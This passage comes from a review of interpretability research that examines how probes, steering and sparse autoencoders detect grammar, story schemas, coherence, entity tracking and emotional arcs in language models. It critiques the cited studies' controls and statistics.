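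They repeated this for three grammatical phenomena in four models and 15 languages, although not every phenomenon exists in every language. Directions learned in one language consistently worked in others, and worked better when the two languages had more similar grammars. The directions also worked with words they had not been trained on. As a control, the researchers replaced the verbs with unrelated words, so that "dog" became the correct word after "the man" and "run" after "the men". The directions had much less effect there, so they do not simply push the model towards any answer paired with a plural noun.

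A model may process grammar more similarly across languages that mark it in their word forms. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) compared the attention heads that help choose a verb form in 29 languages. The heads were most similar among languages whose verbs change with the subject, and less similar between those languages and ones such as Chinese, whose verbs do not change. English fell in between, and its heads more closely resembled those of the inflecting languages when the verb needed its third-person "-s". The prompts explicitly asked for a conjugation, and the researchers kept only cases where the model answered correctly, so ordinary text might give a different result.

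None of these studies compares nouns with verbs across languages, and their samples leave out most of the world's languages. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) warns against extending such results to all languages with little training text or with very different word structure. It also recommends first establishing what varies in a comparison, because a feature that seems to track a language may only track its writing system.

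### Consequences for the four views

The strongest support for the shared-code view comes from work on number and gender, where one direction can serve many words and even several languages. Houghton and colleagues' results contradict the simplest form of the view, in which every verb receives the same added vector. The view could still allow for a product of word and class, since that is linear in the word once the class is fixed. Houghton and colleagues did not train a probe on some words and test it on others, so it is still unknown whether one noun–verb direction also works for words the probe has not seen.

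The absence of class information before the first layer only weakly supports the hierarchy view, because it would follow from any account. A version of that view in which grammar replaces word identity in later layers looks wrong, because the word effect is still the largest of the three at the final layer.

The product formula supports the difference-in-kind view by confirming that a model needs more than a list of concepts to represent who does what. But it also weakens that view by showing that an ordinary linear probe can read such a structure from a single activation, provided the researcher knows which roles to look for. If a model bound "suspect" to a participant in the way it binds "subject" to "actor", a probe could decode the story's roles too. The evidence so far comes from sentences with three slots in a fixed order, and a story has no such template.

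Word identity cannot explain a probe that distinguishes two uses of the same word, or a direction that works in a language it was not trained on, and both results weaken the sceptical view. The result from the artificial language supports that view, because the form of the network produced structure that the language did not contain. The size of the interaction is also a reason to test part-of-speech probes on new words as well as new sentences.

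## Whether activations hold story structure or only its usual wording

Unlike part-of-speech probes, probes for stories seldom predict the property that researchers want to find. Nobody appears to have trained a probe to recognise a narrative schema, such as Chambers and Jurafsky's schema for criminal prosecution, across many differently worded stories. Researchers have instead probed for properties that are easier to label, some closer to a schema than others.

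| Stand-in | What the probe or model has to predict | What it shares with a schema | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of events | Which of two everyday events comes first | The typical sequence | The participants and their roles |
| Coherence | Whether a later event contradicts an earlier one | Expectations about what fits together | Which kind of story it is |
| Shared message | Whether two stories illustrate the same proverb | Independence from wording | The particular events and roles |
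| Genre | Whether a passage is narrative, instructions, code and so on | Very little | Whatever distinguishes one plot from another |
| Narrative word classes | Whether a word refers to a character, time, place or cause | Some of the parts that make up events | How the parts combine |

Shuffling a story's sentences would destroy its plot but leave nearly all the genre and word-class labels unchanged, so these labels depend little on story structure. Narrativity is similar to genre in this way. In *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) found SAE features that are more active in texts with higher narrativity, but the automatic descriptions of many of these features mention punctuation or syntax.

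### Everyday scripts in BERT

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) came closer to studying schemas than most later researchers did. In *Probing Script Knowledge from Pre-Trained Models*, they tested BERT on 60 activities, dividing script knowledge into three parts: which events belong to an activity, which event comes first, and in what order the events happen.

The membership test put a blank between an activity, such as "Clean laundry", and a candidate event, such as "Gather dirty clothes", and compared the probabilities BERT gave "include" and "except" in the blank. The order test put the blank between two events and compared "before" with "after". The test for the first event scored each candidate after the words "start with". The membership and order tests thus rely on BERT's predictions instead of a probe on its activations.

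| Task | Measure (maximum 100) | Original BERT | BERT after training on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which events belong | F-score | 1.2 | 38.5 |
| Which event comes first | Accuracy | 18.3 | 21.7 |
| Order of events | Overlap with the correct order | 63.8 | 62.9 |

The F-score is high only if BERT finds most of the right events and adds few wrong ones. Jin and colleagues conclude that BERT captures the typical order of events well but barely encodes which events belong to an activity or which one starts it.

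The result for membership may partly reflect how the question was posed. In one variant, Jin and colleagues kept BERT fixed and trained only the prompt. BERT then accepted almost every event in the pool, so it found 98.7% of the right ones, but only 0.5% of its choices were correct. They suggest that filling this kind of blank is too unlike what BERT learned to do in training. Training BERT itself on the task raised the score a lot but also changed the model, so the higher score is weak evidence about what the original BERT contained.

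The favourable result for order is less secure than it looks, because a random order also does fairly well on the measure used. The measure is based on the longest series of items that appears in the same order in both the predicted and the correct script, with gaps allowed. If each event counts as one item, a random order of three events has an average overlap of two, or 67%. The average is 56% for five events and lower for longer scripts. Jin and colleagues report no score for random order. Training BERT on the task did not improve its score, which could mean that BERT already encoded the order or that the measure is barely sensitive to that information.

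BERT dates from 2018, so these results are mainly of historical interest, but they do show that a model can represent one part of a schema without another. For example, a model might encode that paying comes after eating without grouping either event under "restaurant".

### Words for characters, times, places and causes

Bei, Chun and colleagues (2026), in *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?*, probed BERT for four components of narrative: character, time, space and causality. They divided the first five chapters of *Pride and Prejudice* into 5,088 words and short phrases. They had ChatGPT propose a label for each, with "others" for anything that fitted none of the four, and then checked every label by hand.

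A linear probe on BERT's final layer reached 94% accuracy. When Bei and colleagues replaced the activations with random vectors that had the same spread, the same kind of probe reached 47%. They conclude that BERT encodes meaningful narrative information.

However, 70.1% of the labels are "others", so always answering "others" would score 70%. The probe on random vectors scored only 47% because Bei and colleagues trained it to pay attention to rare labels, giving a mistake on a causality word about 150 times the weight of a mistake on an "others" word. That weighting is sensible, but it makes 47% a very low baseline.

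The random vectors are also a weak control because each occurrence of a word got its own vector, so the probe couldn't learn that "she" refers to a character. Hewitt and Liang's baselines are stricter because they let the probe use the word's identity. A fairer comparison for the 94% would be a baseline that gives each word its most common label. It would probably do well, since pronouns make up 59.9% of the character labels and proper nouns another 18.9%.

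The probe may need little information about the story to predict the causality label. The label applies to only 25 words in the five chapters, all of them instances of seven words: "for" (11 times), "therefore" (6), "because" (3), "since" (2), "consequently", "thereby" and "so". Eight of the 25 were in the test set. The reported scores imply that the probe found six of them and wrongly labelled six other words as causal. Bei and colleagues point out that telling the causal "for" from other uses would be a real achievement, but they also found that "for" was labelled inconsistently. It counts as causality in "what an establishment it would be for one of them" but not in "What a fine thing for our girls".

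Part of speech is an even more serious alternative explanation. Words for space are mostly prepositions and nouns, and words for characters are mostly pronouns and names. Bei and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions partly created this link, and they leave it to future work to compare their results with a classifier that uses only parts of speech. Without that comparison, their result could largely be more evidence that BERT's activations encode grammar.

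Even a perfect score would not be evidence of a schema, because the label "character" fits Mr. Bennet whether he helps his daughters or abandons them.

### Genre from an average of activations

A genre label applies to a whole passage, so it is closer to a schema in the length of text it covers, though not in content. In *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025) tested whether a passage's genre could be identified from the activations of Mistral-7B. They split texts into chunks, mostly paragraphs, averaged the activations over each chunk, and trained a range of simple classifiers on the averages.

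The study used two datasets. The first consisted of texts that an instruction-tuned version of Mistral wrote in response to 669 prompts. GPT-4 divided these texts into chunks of narrative, explanation, instructions, speech and code, and people removed the mislabelled chunks. The second was an existing collection of web texts, which the researchers grouped into eight categories such as news reports, sports reports, opinion and personal blogs. With every category weighted equally, the best probes reached F-scores of 0.98 on the generated texts and 0.71 on the web texts (1 is perfect).

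Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues ran the same probes on a copy of Mistral with random weights. Probes on the trained model did better on both datasets, which they take as evidence that the probes do not rely on spurious correlations. This is a much better control than random vectors, because the untrained network still receives the words. But it doesn't rule out spurious correlations, because training also improves how a model represents vocabulary, topic and style. A probe that relies on any of these could beat the untrained network without detecting story structure.

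Such cues are easy to find in the generated texts. Code looks unlike prose, and one sample story opens with "Once upon a time". The large drop on web texts fits this explanation because their categories resemble each other more, although Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues also point to the larger number of categories. Comparing the results with those of a classifier given only the words would show how much the activations add. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) probes for events in stories that models write and compares the probes with predictors given only the text.

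The labels also depend on the style of each paragraph rather than the story it belongs to. In a tale about an inventor called Archimedes, who builds a machine to predict the future, most paragraphs are labeled narrative, but the one that describes the machine is labeled explanation, though it belongs to the same plot. A probe that reproduces these labels perfectly detects a style of writing, so it would put the tale of Archimedes and the story of a bank robbery in the same class.

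### A vegetarian orders a cheeseburger

*Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (de Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models register incoherence in stories, such as one in which Mary is a vegetarian but later orders a cheeseburger. To notice the problem, a reader has to connect two details that may be several sentences apart.

De Langis and colleagues used 25 pairs of stories. Psychologists had written 18 of the pairs for research on human readers, and de Langis and colleagues wrote the other seven with help from Claude. The two stories in a pair differ only in a passage in the middle, so the target sentence that comes after it is the same in both. In one pair, Tim puts on old faded jeans, which is odd only in the version where he is going to a formal restaurant.

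The target sentence and everything after it are identical within each pair, so a probe that reads the activation at the end of that sentence can't succeed just by recognising its words. Any difference in the activation must come from the earlier passage. De Langis and colleagues also kept both stories of a pair together in either the training set or the test set, so they tested the probe only on stories it had not been trained on in either version. This controls for wording much better than the studies of word classes and genre did.

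They trained linear probes on six models, two of which write out their reasoning before they answer. They also measured perplexity, which is higher the less probable a model finds a text, to see whether the target sentence was less expected in the incoherent version. Finally, they asked each model about the coherence of every story. The paper reports how accurately each method separated coherent from incoherent stories:

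| Model | Probe at target sentence | Probe at end of story | Perplexity of target sentence | Model's answers about coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.0% | 66.7% | 88.0% | 59.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.2% | 81.7% | 88.0% | 76.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80.0% | 68.3% | 68.9% | 72.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.8% | 81.7% | 83.0% | 70.7% |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B (reasoning) | 85.0% | 60.0% | 84.5% | 51.7% |
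| Qwen3 8B (reasoning) | 84.2% | 62.5% | 77.2% | 73.7% |

At the target sentence, every probe reached at least 80% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. By the end of the story, accuracy had fallen by 12 to 25 points. De Langis and colleagues suggest that the model may lose information about the contradiction as it processes later text, or may keep it at the target sentence, where attention can still retrieve it, without copying it to the last token. In the second case, a probe at the last token would miss information the model still has, so the drop doesn't show that the model has lost it.

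Twenty-five pairs make 50 stories, which is few for a probe. If the 50 results were independent, the standard error of an accuracy of 80% would be

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) ≈ 0.057

An accuracy of 80% on 50 stories has a 95% confidence interval of 69% to 91% if the results are independent. But the two stories in a pair share most of their text, so their results may not be. If the probe always got both right or both wrong, there would be only 25 independent results, and the interval would widen to between 64% and 96%. Both intervals exclude 50%, so the probes almost certainly detect something. The 60% accuracy at the end of the story is compatible with guessing, because its interval is 46% to 74% even with 50 independent results. All these accuracies may be slightly too high if they come from the best of each model's many layers.

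The probes could be detecting surprise rather than contradiction. An unexpected event raises perplexity whether or not it contradicts anything, and de Langis and colleagues warn that their probes may have picked up unexpectedness. Good stories contain many events that are unexpected but coherent, such as a timid character finally standing up to a bully. Separating surprise from contradiction would require a third version of each story, in which the target sentence is surprising but coherent.

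### Violated settings and violated traits

De Langis and colleagues sorted the contradictions into two types. In 10 pairs, an event conflicts with the setting, as when someone wears old jeans to a formal restaurant. In the other 15, a character acts against an established trait, like Mary with her cheeseburger. Probes generally detected conflicts with the setting more accurately. The researchers suggest that the models rely more on general world knowledge than on what the story has established.

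The first type is close to a violated script, because people usually dress a certain way at a formal restaurant. The second type depends on Mary's diet, which the model has to get from the story. If the difference is real, it suggests that models have learned typical situations better than they track individual characters.

The evidence for it is limited, though, because one set has only 20 stories (10 pairs) and the other has 30 (15 pairs). If a probe scored 90% on the first and 80% on the second, that 10-point difference would have a margin of error of about 19 points. The pattern recurs across models, but they were all tested on the same stories, so a few easy ones could produce it in every model.

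Conflicts with the setting raised perplexity by more points than conflicts with a trait, partly because perplexity started higher. In the original 18 pairs, a conflict with the setting raised Llama 70B's average perplexity from 16.0 to 31.3, and a conflict with a trait raised it from 6.3 to 11.7. The first increase is nearly three times as large in points, but both roughly double the starting value. Proportionally, conflicts with the setting had the larger effect in four of the six models and the smaller effect in the other two.

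The comparison with people is also inconclusive. Readers spent about the same time on the target sentence in both types of story, 1.97 seconds for settings and 1.91 for traits. De Langis and colleagues take this as a sign that people are equally sensitive to both. But the measure comparable to the models' results is how much a contradiction slowed reading in each type, and they had too little data to test that.

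### Comparing the probe with the model's answers

The models' explicit ratings distinguished coherent from incoherent stories much less well than the probes did. De Langis and colleagues asked the models to rate each story's coherence from 1 to 7, using 30 variations of the prompt. Llama 70B rated the coherent stories 6.47 on average and the incoherent ones 4.61. Qwen 7B gave them 6.63 and 6.61, and four of the six models separated them by less than a point. Asking a true-or-false question about coherence did not help, and ratings of quality differed even less between the two kinds of story. Reasoning before answering sometimes made the judgments worse, as when Qwen3's reasoning described it as odd that a character who goes for walks also does other exercise.

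De Langis and colleagues see a gap between what the models represent internally and what they can report. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, report a similar gap for factual questions. From fifty labelled questions, they computed the average difference between a model's activations for correct and incorrect answers, then used that direction to choose among the answers to new questions. On one set of questions, this method chose the correct answer 66.5% of the time with a small Gemma model, compared with 44.4% for choosing the answer whose text had the highest probability under the model. But text probability was their only measure of the model's own answer, and the model might have done better if the prompt had listed all the options and asked it to pick one. An apparent gap between what a model represents and what it reports can therefore result from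 how the model is questioned.

Several details suggest that this applies to the story ratings. When a model rates one story at a time, the score depends on how strict the model is, and most of these models gave nearly everything a high score. It might be easier for a model to see both versions of a story and pick the one that contains a contradiction. One of the three coherence prompts also asked for the story's "quality", though it then defined the scale in terms of coherence.

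The probe and the model also did different tasks. The probe learned from labelled examples and read the activation at the target sentence, where any contradiction would appear. The model had no examples and judged the whole story after it ended, so a probe that reads the activation at the end of the story is the fairer comparison. Averaged over the six models, that probe was right 70% of the time, compared with 67% for the models' answers and 87% for the probe at the target sentence.

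Perplexity, which is calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to the next token, narrows the gap further: it separated the stories with 82% accuracy on average. Because these probabilities are the model's ordinary output, much of the sensitivity to contradictions is already visible there. The remaining gap is between predicting text and answering a question about it, and the story pairs give no strong reason to think that the activations contain a judgement of coherence that the output lacks.

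### Stories with the same message

The nearest thing to a direct test of schemas is *When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026), which uses 872 short narratives that people wrote to illustrate a proverb. Two of them share a message but few events or words. In one, someone looks back on the hardships of starting a business. In the other, a young presenter called Lily becomes stronger and more respected with each obstacle.

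For each story, McGovern and colleagues assembled a pool of other stories, some illustrating the same proverb and some not. In both groups, only some stories resembled the first one on the surface. The researchers then tested whether a probe on the activations of Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters could rank the stories with the same proverb above the rest.

They scored the rankings by mean average precision. Suppose two stories in a pool share the proverb, and the probe ranks them first and fourth. The fraction of correct stories so far is 1 of 1 at the first match and 2 of 4 at the second, so the ranking scores the average of 1 and 0.5, which is 0.75. A perfect ranking scores 1.

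The best probe scored 0.35, and ranking stories by how similar their activations were scored 0.32. Single layers scored between 0.33 and 0.35, so no layer stood out. Asking the models to rate the candidates gave almost the same score as the probe, 0.35. In that test, the smallest and largest models ranked a matching story above a non-matching one 49% and 45% of the time, respectively, where chance is 50%. A ranking no better than random can therefore score 0.35, and if the probe's pools had a similar make-up, the probe detected little or no story structure.

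The failure may lie in the method or in the models. The task is possible, because GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 0.82 when asked. Researchers outside the companies can't probe those two models, so it is unknown whether their activations would reveal the shared message. The result may also depend on which token positions are read. The paper describes its representation of a story both as the average over all tokens and as the final token, and de Langis and colleagues' results show how much this choice can affect the outcome.

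McGovern and colleagues' labels are proverbs, which are also more abstract than Chambers and Jurafsky's schemas. Many sequences of events can illustrate "slow and steady wins the race", including a race, a career and a savings plan. A model could therefore represent a story's sequence of events without representing its moral.

In the same study, McGovern and colleagues also probed for rhetorical parallels in Augustine's Latin sermons, such as a series of phrases with the same structure. The best probe scored 0.93, but a baseline that used only the distance between two passages scored 0.98, because parallel phrases are usually close together. Without that baseline, the probe's score would have looked like strong evidence that the model represents rhetoric.

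Human judgements are another possible source of labels. In *SemEval-2026 Task 4* (Hatzel, Artemova and colleagues, 2026), annotators read a plot summary and decided which of two others told the more similar story. Their instructions were to consider the course of action, the outcome and the theme, but not the setting. In the guidelines' example, Anna loses her purse and searches for it in vain, then Dan finds and returns it. A story about a man who loses his ring while swimming and gets it back from a stranger is a better match than one about a man who finds his lost backpack himself.

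Counting shared words picked the right summary 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so wording gives little help. Models that turn each text into a single vector scored between 59% and 67%, so the best of them must have captured something beyond shared words. Hatzel and colleagues made the task hard on purpose by keeping only cases on which two language models disagreed. They estimate that an individual annotator was right about 78% of the time. Annotators cited the theme as important in 98.6% of their decisions but the course of action in only 69.5%, so the labels measure something looser than a sequence of events.

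### A test that crosses plot with wording

Stories with similar plots tend to use similar words, so a probe trained on ordinary stories can rely on either the plot or the wording. Researchers can separate the two by using some stories that tell the same plot in different words and others that tell different plots in the same words.

Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, used this kind of design to study coherence in very short texts. In one set, Megan eats one piece of fruit and leaves another, and the next morning she "again" eats an apple. The "again" makes sense only if she ate an apple the day before. The researchers independently varied whether the eaten fruit was an apple and whether the uneaten fruit was, then measured how improbable the final "apple" was under ten models trained or tested on Dutch.

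The word was least surprising when both pieces of fruit were apples, more surprising when only the eaten one was, more surprising still when only the uneaten one was, and most surprising when neither was. The models therefore responded both to what Megan had done and to the presence of the word "apple". Human readers show a similar illusion, so the influence of wording doesn't by itself prove that a model has misunderstood. But if the experiment hadn't separated the two influences, the whole effect would have been attributed to coherence.

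The same idea works for plots. Take two simple ones, in which either the culprit or an innocent person is punished:

| Plot | First wording | Second wording |
|---|---|---|
| The culprit is punished | Cole robbed a bank while Reed slept. Police arrested Cole. Reed testified, and the jury convicted Cole. | Ana poisoned the duke's horses while Ines prayed. Guards seized Ana. Ines gave evidence, and the judge banished Ana. |
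| An innocent person is punished | Reed robbed a bank while Cole slept. Police arrested Cole. Reed testified, and the jury convicted Cole. | Ines poisoned the duke's horses while Ana prayed. Guards seized Ana. Ines gave evidence, and the judge banished Ana. |

The two stories in each column contain exactly the same words the same number of times, and they match in topic, genre and length. A classifier that counts words cannot tell them apart, so any accuracy above 50% has to come from word order. The stories in each row share a plot but hardly any verbs or nouns. A researcher would train the probe on the bank robbery story and many other wordings, then test it on wordings left out of training, such as the poisoned horses story.

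Even with this design, a probe could learn a shortcut, which is to check whether the first and last names match. In the top row, the first person named is also the one who is punished, while in the bottom row the other person is punished. Writing half the stories as "While Reed slept, Cole robbed a bank" removes the pattern without changing the words. Each new set of plots needs a similar search for shortcuts.

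The design also allows the analysis that Houghton and colleagues applied to words and their classes, with wordings in place of words and plots in place of classes. If the activations contain plot information only in the interaction between plot and wording, a probe will have to learn each wording separately and will fail on new ones.

The test needs many more stories than the 50 in de Langis and colleagues' study. Estimating an accuracy of about 80% to within five points takes roughly 250 independent results, and two stories that differ only in who robbed the bank are not independent. Readers would also have to confirm that stories in the same row share a plot. Agreement among Hatzel and colleagues' annotators was only 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, though their cases were selected for difficulty.

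A linear probe that works on new wordings would support the shared-code view, and a drop in accuracy to about 50% would support the sceptical one. If stories differ in kind, a probe on the average activation should fail, but a probe that compares the activations for the culprit with those for the person punished might succeed. Success would be evidence for bound roles, and the next step would be to repeat the test with longer plots, where the model has to keep track of the roles over many more events.

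## How a model tracks a story as it unfolds

A story is a series of changes, but most probes receive a single activation or an average of many. This input is enough if the activation at each new token summarizes the current state of the story. If the information is instead spread over many tokens, it shows up only in how activations change from one token to the next.

Suppose a probe measures how happy a story is after each of three paragraphs. One story scores 2, 8 and 5, and another scores 8, 2 and 5. Both end at 5 and average 5, so this probe can't distinguish them using either the last activation or the average, even though the hero's luck rises and then falls in the first story and falls and then rises in the second. Ordinary probe training also ignores order, because it treats every token as a separate example and shuffling the examples makes no difference.

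The last activation may still differ between the two stories along some other direction, because attention can gather information from any earlier token. But the model could also leave that information at the earlier tokens and retrieve it only when needed.

### Who is where after each sentence

Liu (2026), in *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, used probes to try to recover the facts of a story after every sentence. In each computer-generated story, four people move between six rooms and carry three objects. If Mary picks up the football in the kitchen and walks to the garden, the football is now in the garden, although the sentence about her walk doesn't mention it. If she puts it down and leaves, it stays there. A simulator computed where each person and object was after each sentence, and the probes were given Qwen2.5-7B's activation at the sentence's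 final punctuation mark.

A linear probe trained directly on the objects' locations was right 42.0% of the time. Liu's structured decoder divides the task into three steps:

1. A small network takes the activation for each sentence and scores every possible location of each person and every possible holder of each object.
2. A transition model picks the most plausible sequence of states for the whole story.
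3. A fixed rule gives the location of each object. If someone is holding it, it is where that person is. Otherwise it is where it was after the previous sentence.

In the second step, a sequence of states y₁, …, y_T, such as Mary's location after each sentence, gets the score

π(y₁) + Σₜ uₜ(yₜ) + Σₜ [A(yₜ₋₁, yₜ) + Bₜ(yₜ₋₁, yₜ)]

Here π scores the starting state, and uₜ is the score from the first step. The term A scores how well one state follows another in general, so it can reflect that people mostly stay where they are. Bₜ adjusts this score according to the activation for sentence t. For example, it can raise the score for a change in Mary's location after "Mary went to the garden" and for no change in her location after "John went to the office".

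| Decoder | Object locations correct | Stories without any error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on object locations | 42.0% | 0.0% |
| Each sentence scored separately, then the fixed rule | 46.2% | 0.1% |
| The same with general transition scores (A) | 67.4% | 3.5% |
| The same with A and sentence-dependent scores (B) | 98.1% | 82.8% |

The full decoder doesn't depend on seeing later sentences, since a version that used only the story so far still reached 97.3% accuracy. On their own, though, these figures are not strong evidence that the activations contain the state of the story. Liu also ran the decoder on the input vectors of each sentence's own tokens, which carry nothing from earlier sentences, and accuracy was slightly higher than with the model's activations, at 98.5%. The decoder therefore needed nothing from the language model beyond the words of the current sentence. A sentence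 such as "Mary went to the garden" states the event, and the decoder itself can store it and compute its consequences. Liu warns that high accuracy reflects the decoder's design and its training labels as well as the activations.

This is a larger version of the problem that control tasks address. The decoder's intermediate scores are more informative about the model. When the network scored each sentence separately, it found people's locations only 50.9% of the time, and 98.7% once the transition model could carry locations forward. So the activation at the end of a sentence does not seem to hold everyone's location in a form that a small network can easily extract.

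### Retrieving facts when a question needs them

A model may track a story by keeping a picture of the described world and updating it completely at every change. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) describes such a picture as a situation model. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this, using texts about seven boxes. Each text lists the boxes' contents, describes objects being put in, removed or moved, and ends with an incomplete sentence such as "Box 1 contains the".

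Tang and colleagues trained two sets of linear probes on the activation at that last "the". The first set predicted the location of every object, regardless of which box the sentence named. The second predicted only whether each object was in the named box. For objects mentioned in the text, the first set stayed below 30% accuracy in CodeLlama-13B, where chance is about 12%, while the second came close to 90%, where chance is 50%. The researchers conclude that the model gathers the relevant information once a box is named, rather than building a full record as it processes the text. The model also doesn't seem to apply the changes one by one in successive layers, because the box's earlier contents did not become decodable in earlier layers than its final contents.

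This shortcut leads to predictable mistakes because the model marks a removed object as gone from every box instead of just one. If a peach is taken out of Box 1 and then put into Box 0, a model that works this way would wrongly omit the peach from Box 0. In 300 texts of this type, CodeLlama made that mistake 62% of the time. Llama-3.1-70B made it only 1% of the time, so it evidently handles the order of events better. However, it made many mistakes when a text described removing an object from a box that didn't contain it.

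A model can therefore answer questions correctly without keeping a running record. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that models track entities reliably even when the objects have made-up names. It also recounts that an influential early study decoded entity states from activations, but later work traced most of the decoding accuracy to trivial cases.

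If models treat stories the same way, that could explain why de Langis and colleagues' coherence signal faded by the end of a story. But the box texts may exaggerate the tendency. They name every object and box explicitly, which Tang and colleagues suspect removes much of the reason to keep track along the way.

### Emotional arcs

Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, studied something closer to the overall shape of a story, namely its rise and fall in mood. Their study, from the interpretability company Goodfire, used Llama 3.1 8B and short synthetic stories. They stopped each story after every sentence and asked the model to rate from 0 to 10 how happy the story was. They did the same for sadness, anger, surprise, fear and disgust. Instead of taking the single most likely answer, they averaged over all of them:

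y = (1/10) Σᵢ i · p(i)

where p(i) is the probability the model gives to the rating i. If it gives 6 and 8 a probability of one half each, y is 0.7. The six values after a sentence make up one point, and the points for successive sentences form a path. In one story, happiness drops when the protagonist falls into a hole, and sadness rises when he discovers frightened creatures trapped further down. Both reverse when he rescues them.

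Bigelow and colleagues then ran the stories again without asking anything and recorded the activation at the last token of each sentence. Linear probes on the ninth layer predicted the ratings with a typical error of 0.09 on the scale from 0 to 1. Information about mood is therefore available in a single activation before any question is asked, unlike the contents of all seven boxes. *Goodfire's Meandering on Manifolds*, a non-technical account of the study, treats the probes' accuracy as a reason to trust that the model's answers reflect its beliefs. The accuracy does suggest that the answers have a basis in earlier activations. But the probes were trained on those same answers, so they can't show that the answers are right about the stories.

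To compare ratings with activations, the researchers reduced each to a map with a few dimensions, on which similar points lie close together. A story traces a path across both maps, and the paths look alike, starting in a positive region, passing through a negative one and returning. The reported correlation of 0.92 compares the distances between the six emotions on one map with those on the other, so it doesn't measure how similar the paths are. It is based on only 15 distances, and six concepts with no obvious common structure still gave a correlation of 0.71. The two maps clearly arrange emotions in similar ways, but apart from the probes' accuracy, the evidence that individual stories take the same path across both is mostly visual.

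Steering means adding a vector to the model's activations to push them towards a concept. Bigelow and colleagues made this vector by subtracting the average activation for contrasting texts from the average for texts with a given emotion. Adding it at one layer changed the ratings as intended and moved the whole path of a story towards the corresponding region. It also changed the ratings for other emotions. Steering towards sadness, for example, raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. The size of these side effects had a correlation of 0.65 with the distance between the two emotions on the map. When the researchers used the probes' weights as the vector instead, later layers cancelled the change, so they had to steer seven layers at once. In these experiments, steering changed how the model rated a finished story, not what happened in a story it was writing.

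The researchers created the arc by putting the ratings in order. A probe can predict the current rating without distinguishing a story that sank and recovered from one that was happy throughout. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) likewise describe the emotion representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as tracking the emotion operative at a given token. Bigelow and colleagues also point out that their ratings apply to the whole story, not to a particular character. If one sister is overjoyed at a wedding and the other is furious, six numbers for the whole story can't show which sister feels which emotion.

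### Ambition in two sentences out of thirty-two

Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, followed the concepts of ambition, investigation, democracy and envy through stories word by word. They first had GPT-4o write thousands of pairs of short texts, based on sentences from old books, in which only one text of each pair contained the concept. For ambition, one pair matches "I aim to reach a million followers this year" with a similar remark about wanting followers to see something. The researchers kept a pair only if GPT-4o, in a separate check, gave its two texts opposite labels. On Llama-3-8B, a linear probe for ambition reached about 91% accuracy in the middle layers.

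They then built 50 stories for each concept. Each story has three paragraphs of ten sentences, joined by two transition sentences, and the concept appears only in the transitions. They applied the probe to the activation at the end of every word. Its average output over the 50 stories rose above 0.5 in the transition sentences and fell back below it in the paragraphs. They found similar patterns for the other concepts and in the six other models they tried.

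The probe's output evidently depends on more than how much text has gone by, and it does not stay high just because the probe detected a concept earlier. This makes the probe useful for monitoring what a passage is about, but less useful for finding a plot. A heroine introduced as ambitious is presumably still ambitious ten sentences later, when she is eating breakfast. If the model retains this trait for use later in the story, the probe's output for the breakfast scene does not show it.

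Vocabulary is also a stronger rival explanation than the rise and fall suggests. On the short texts, a probe given only the average of the input vectors, before any layer had processed them, reached 87% for ambition. Abdelwahab and colleagues argue that the stories rule out such a simple explanation, because the pattern disappeared when they gave the probe a running average of all activations since the start. But a running average would hide almost any change this brief. If all sentences are equally long, then when the first transition ends, it makes up only one eleventh of the text so far. Averaging the input vectors of the current sentence alone would be a fairer test, and it might well reproduce the pattern.

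GPT-4o also generated both the training and test texts from the same prompts, so a probe could do well by detecting how GPT-4o writes about ambition. Abdelwahab and colleagues acknowledge this and add that some of the human labels used to check the classifier were quite subjective.

### Events that have not happened yet

Benzon's claim that ChatGPT already "knows" where a story is going implies that a model's state can also contain information about what comes next. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* tested a version of this claim on 2,000 stories by four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters, which were told only to write a long story. Another model identified 23,355 main events and labelled each by whether it changed a character's mind, the relations between characters, or the outside world. These labels apply to any plot, so the researchers could compare stories that had nothing else in common.

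At the end of each event, linear probes used the model's activations to predict the types of later events. In all four models, predictions for at least four events ahead beat a baseline based on how common each type is. The researchers then trained similar predictors on numerical summaries of the text up to the same point. The probes on activations beat these predictors on the next event by 0.04 to 0.09, on a scale where perfect prediction scores 1, but they were not reliably better on any later event. A story full of quarrels will probably contain more quarrels, and a predictor can be trained to pick up that pattern from the text.

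Benzon's prediction therefore has some support, but only for one event ahead. Even that support depends on the quality of the text summaries, since the story so far might contain the same information in a form the summaries don't capture. The event types are also very broad. A betrayal and a wedding both change relations between characters, so a probe could predict the type correctly without any information about how the story turns out.

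### What a standard SAE assumes about time

Sparse autoencoders have the same blind spot as ordinary probes, because they too process each token separately. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, turn this observation into a statistical argument. Training a standard SAE minimises the reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty, added up over all the tokens of a text. One can interpret this as a search for the most probable features, given the activations and some prior expectations. The penalty then stands for the expectations. Because it is a plain sum over tokens, and adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, the expectation it expresses is

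P(z₁, …, z_T) = P(z₁) · P(z₂) · … · P(z_T)

where zₜ is the list of feature strengths at token t and T is the number of tokens. According to this formula, a feature for dragons at one token makes the same feature no more likely at the next. The formula also implies that the number of active features follows the same distribution at the start of a text as after several pages.

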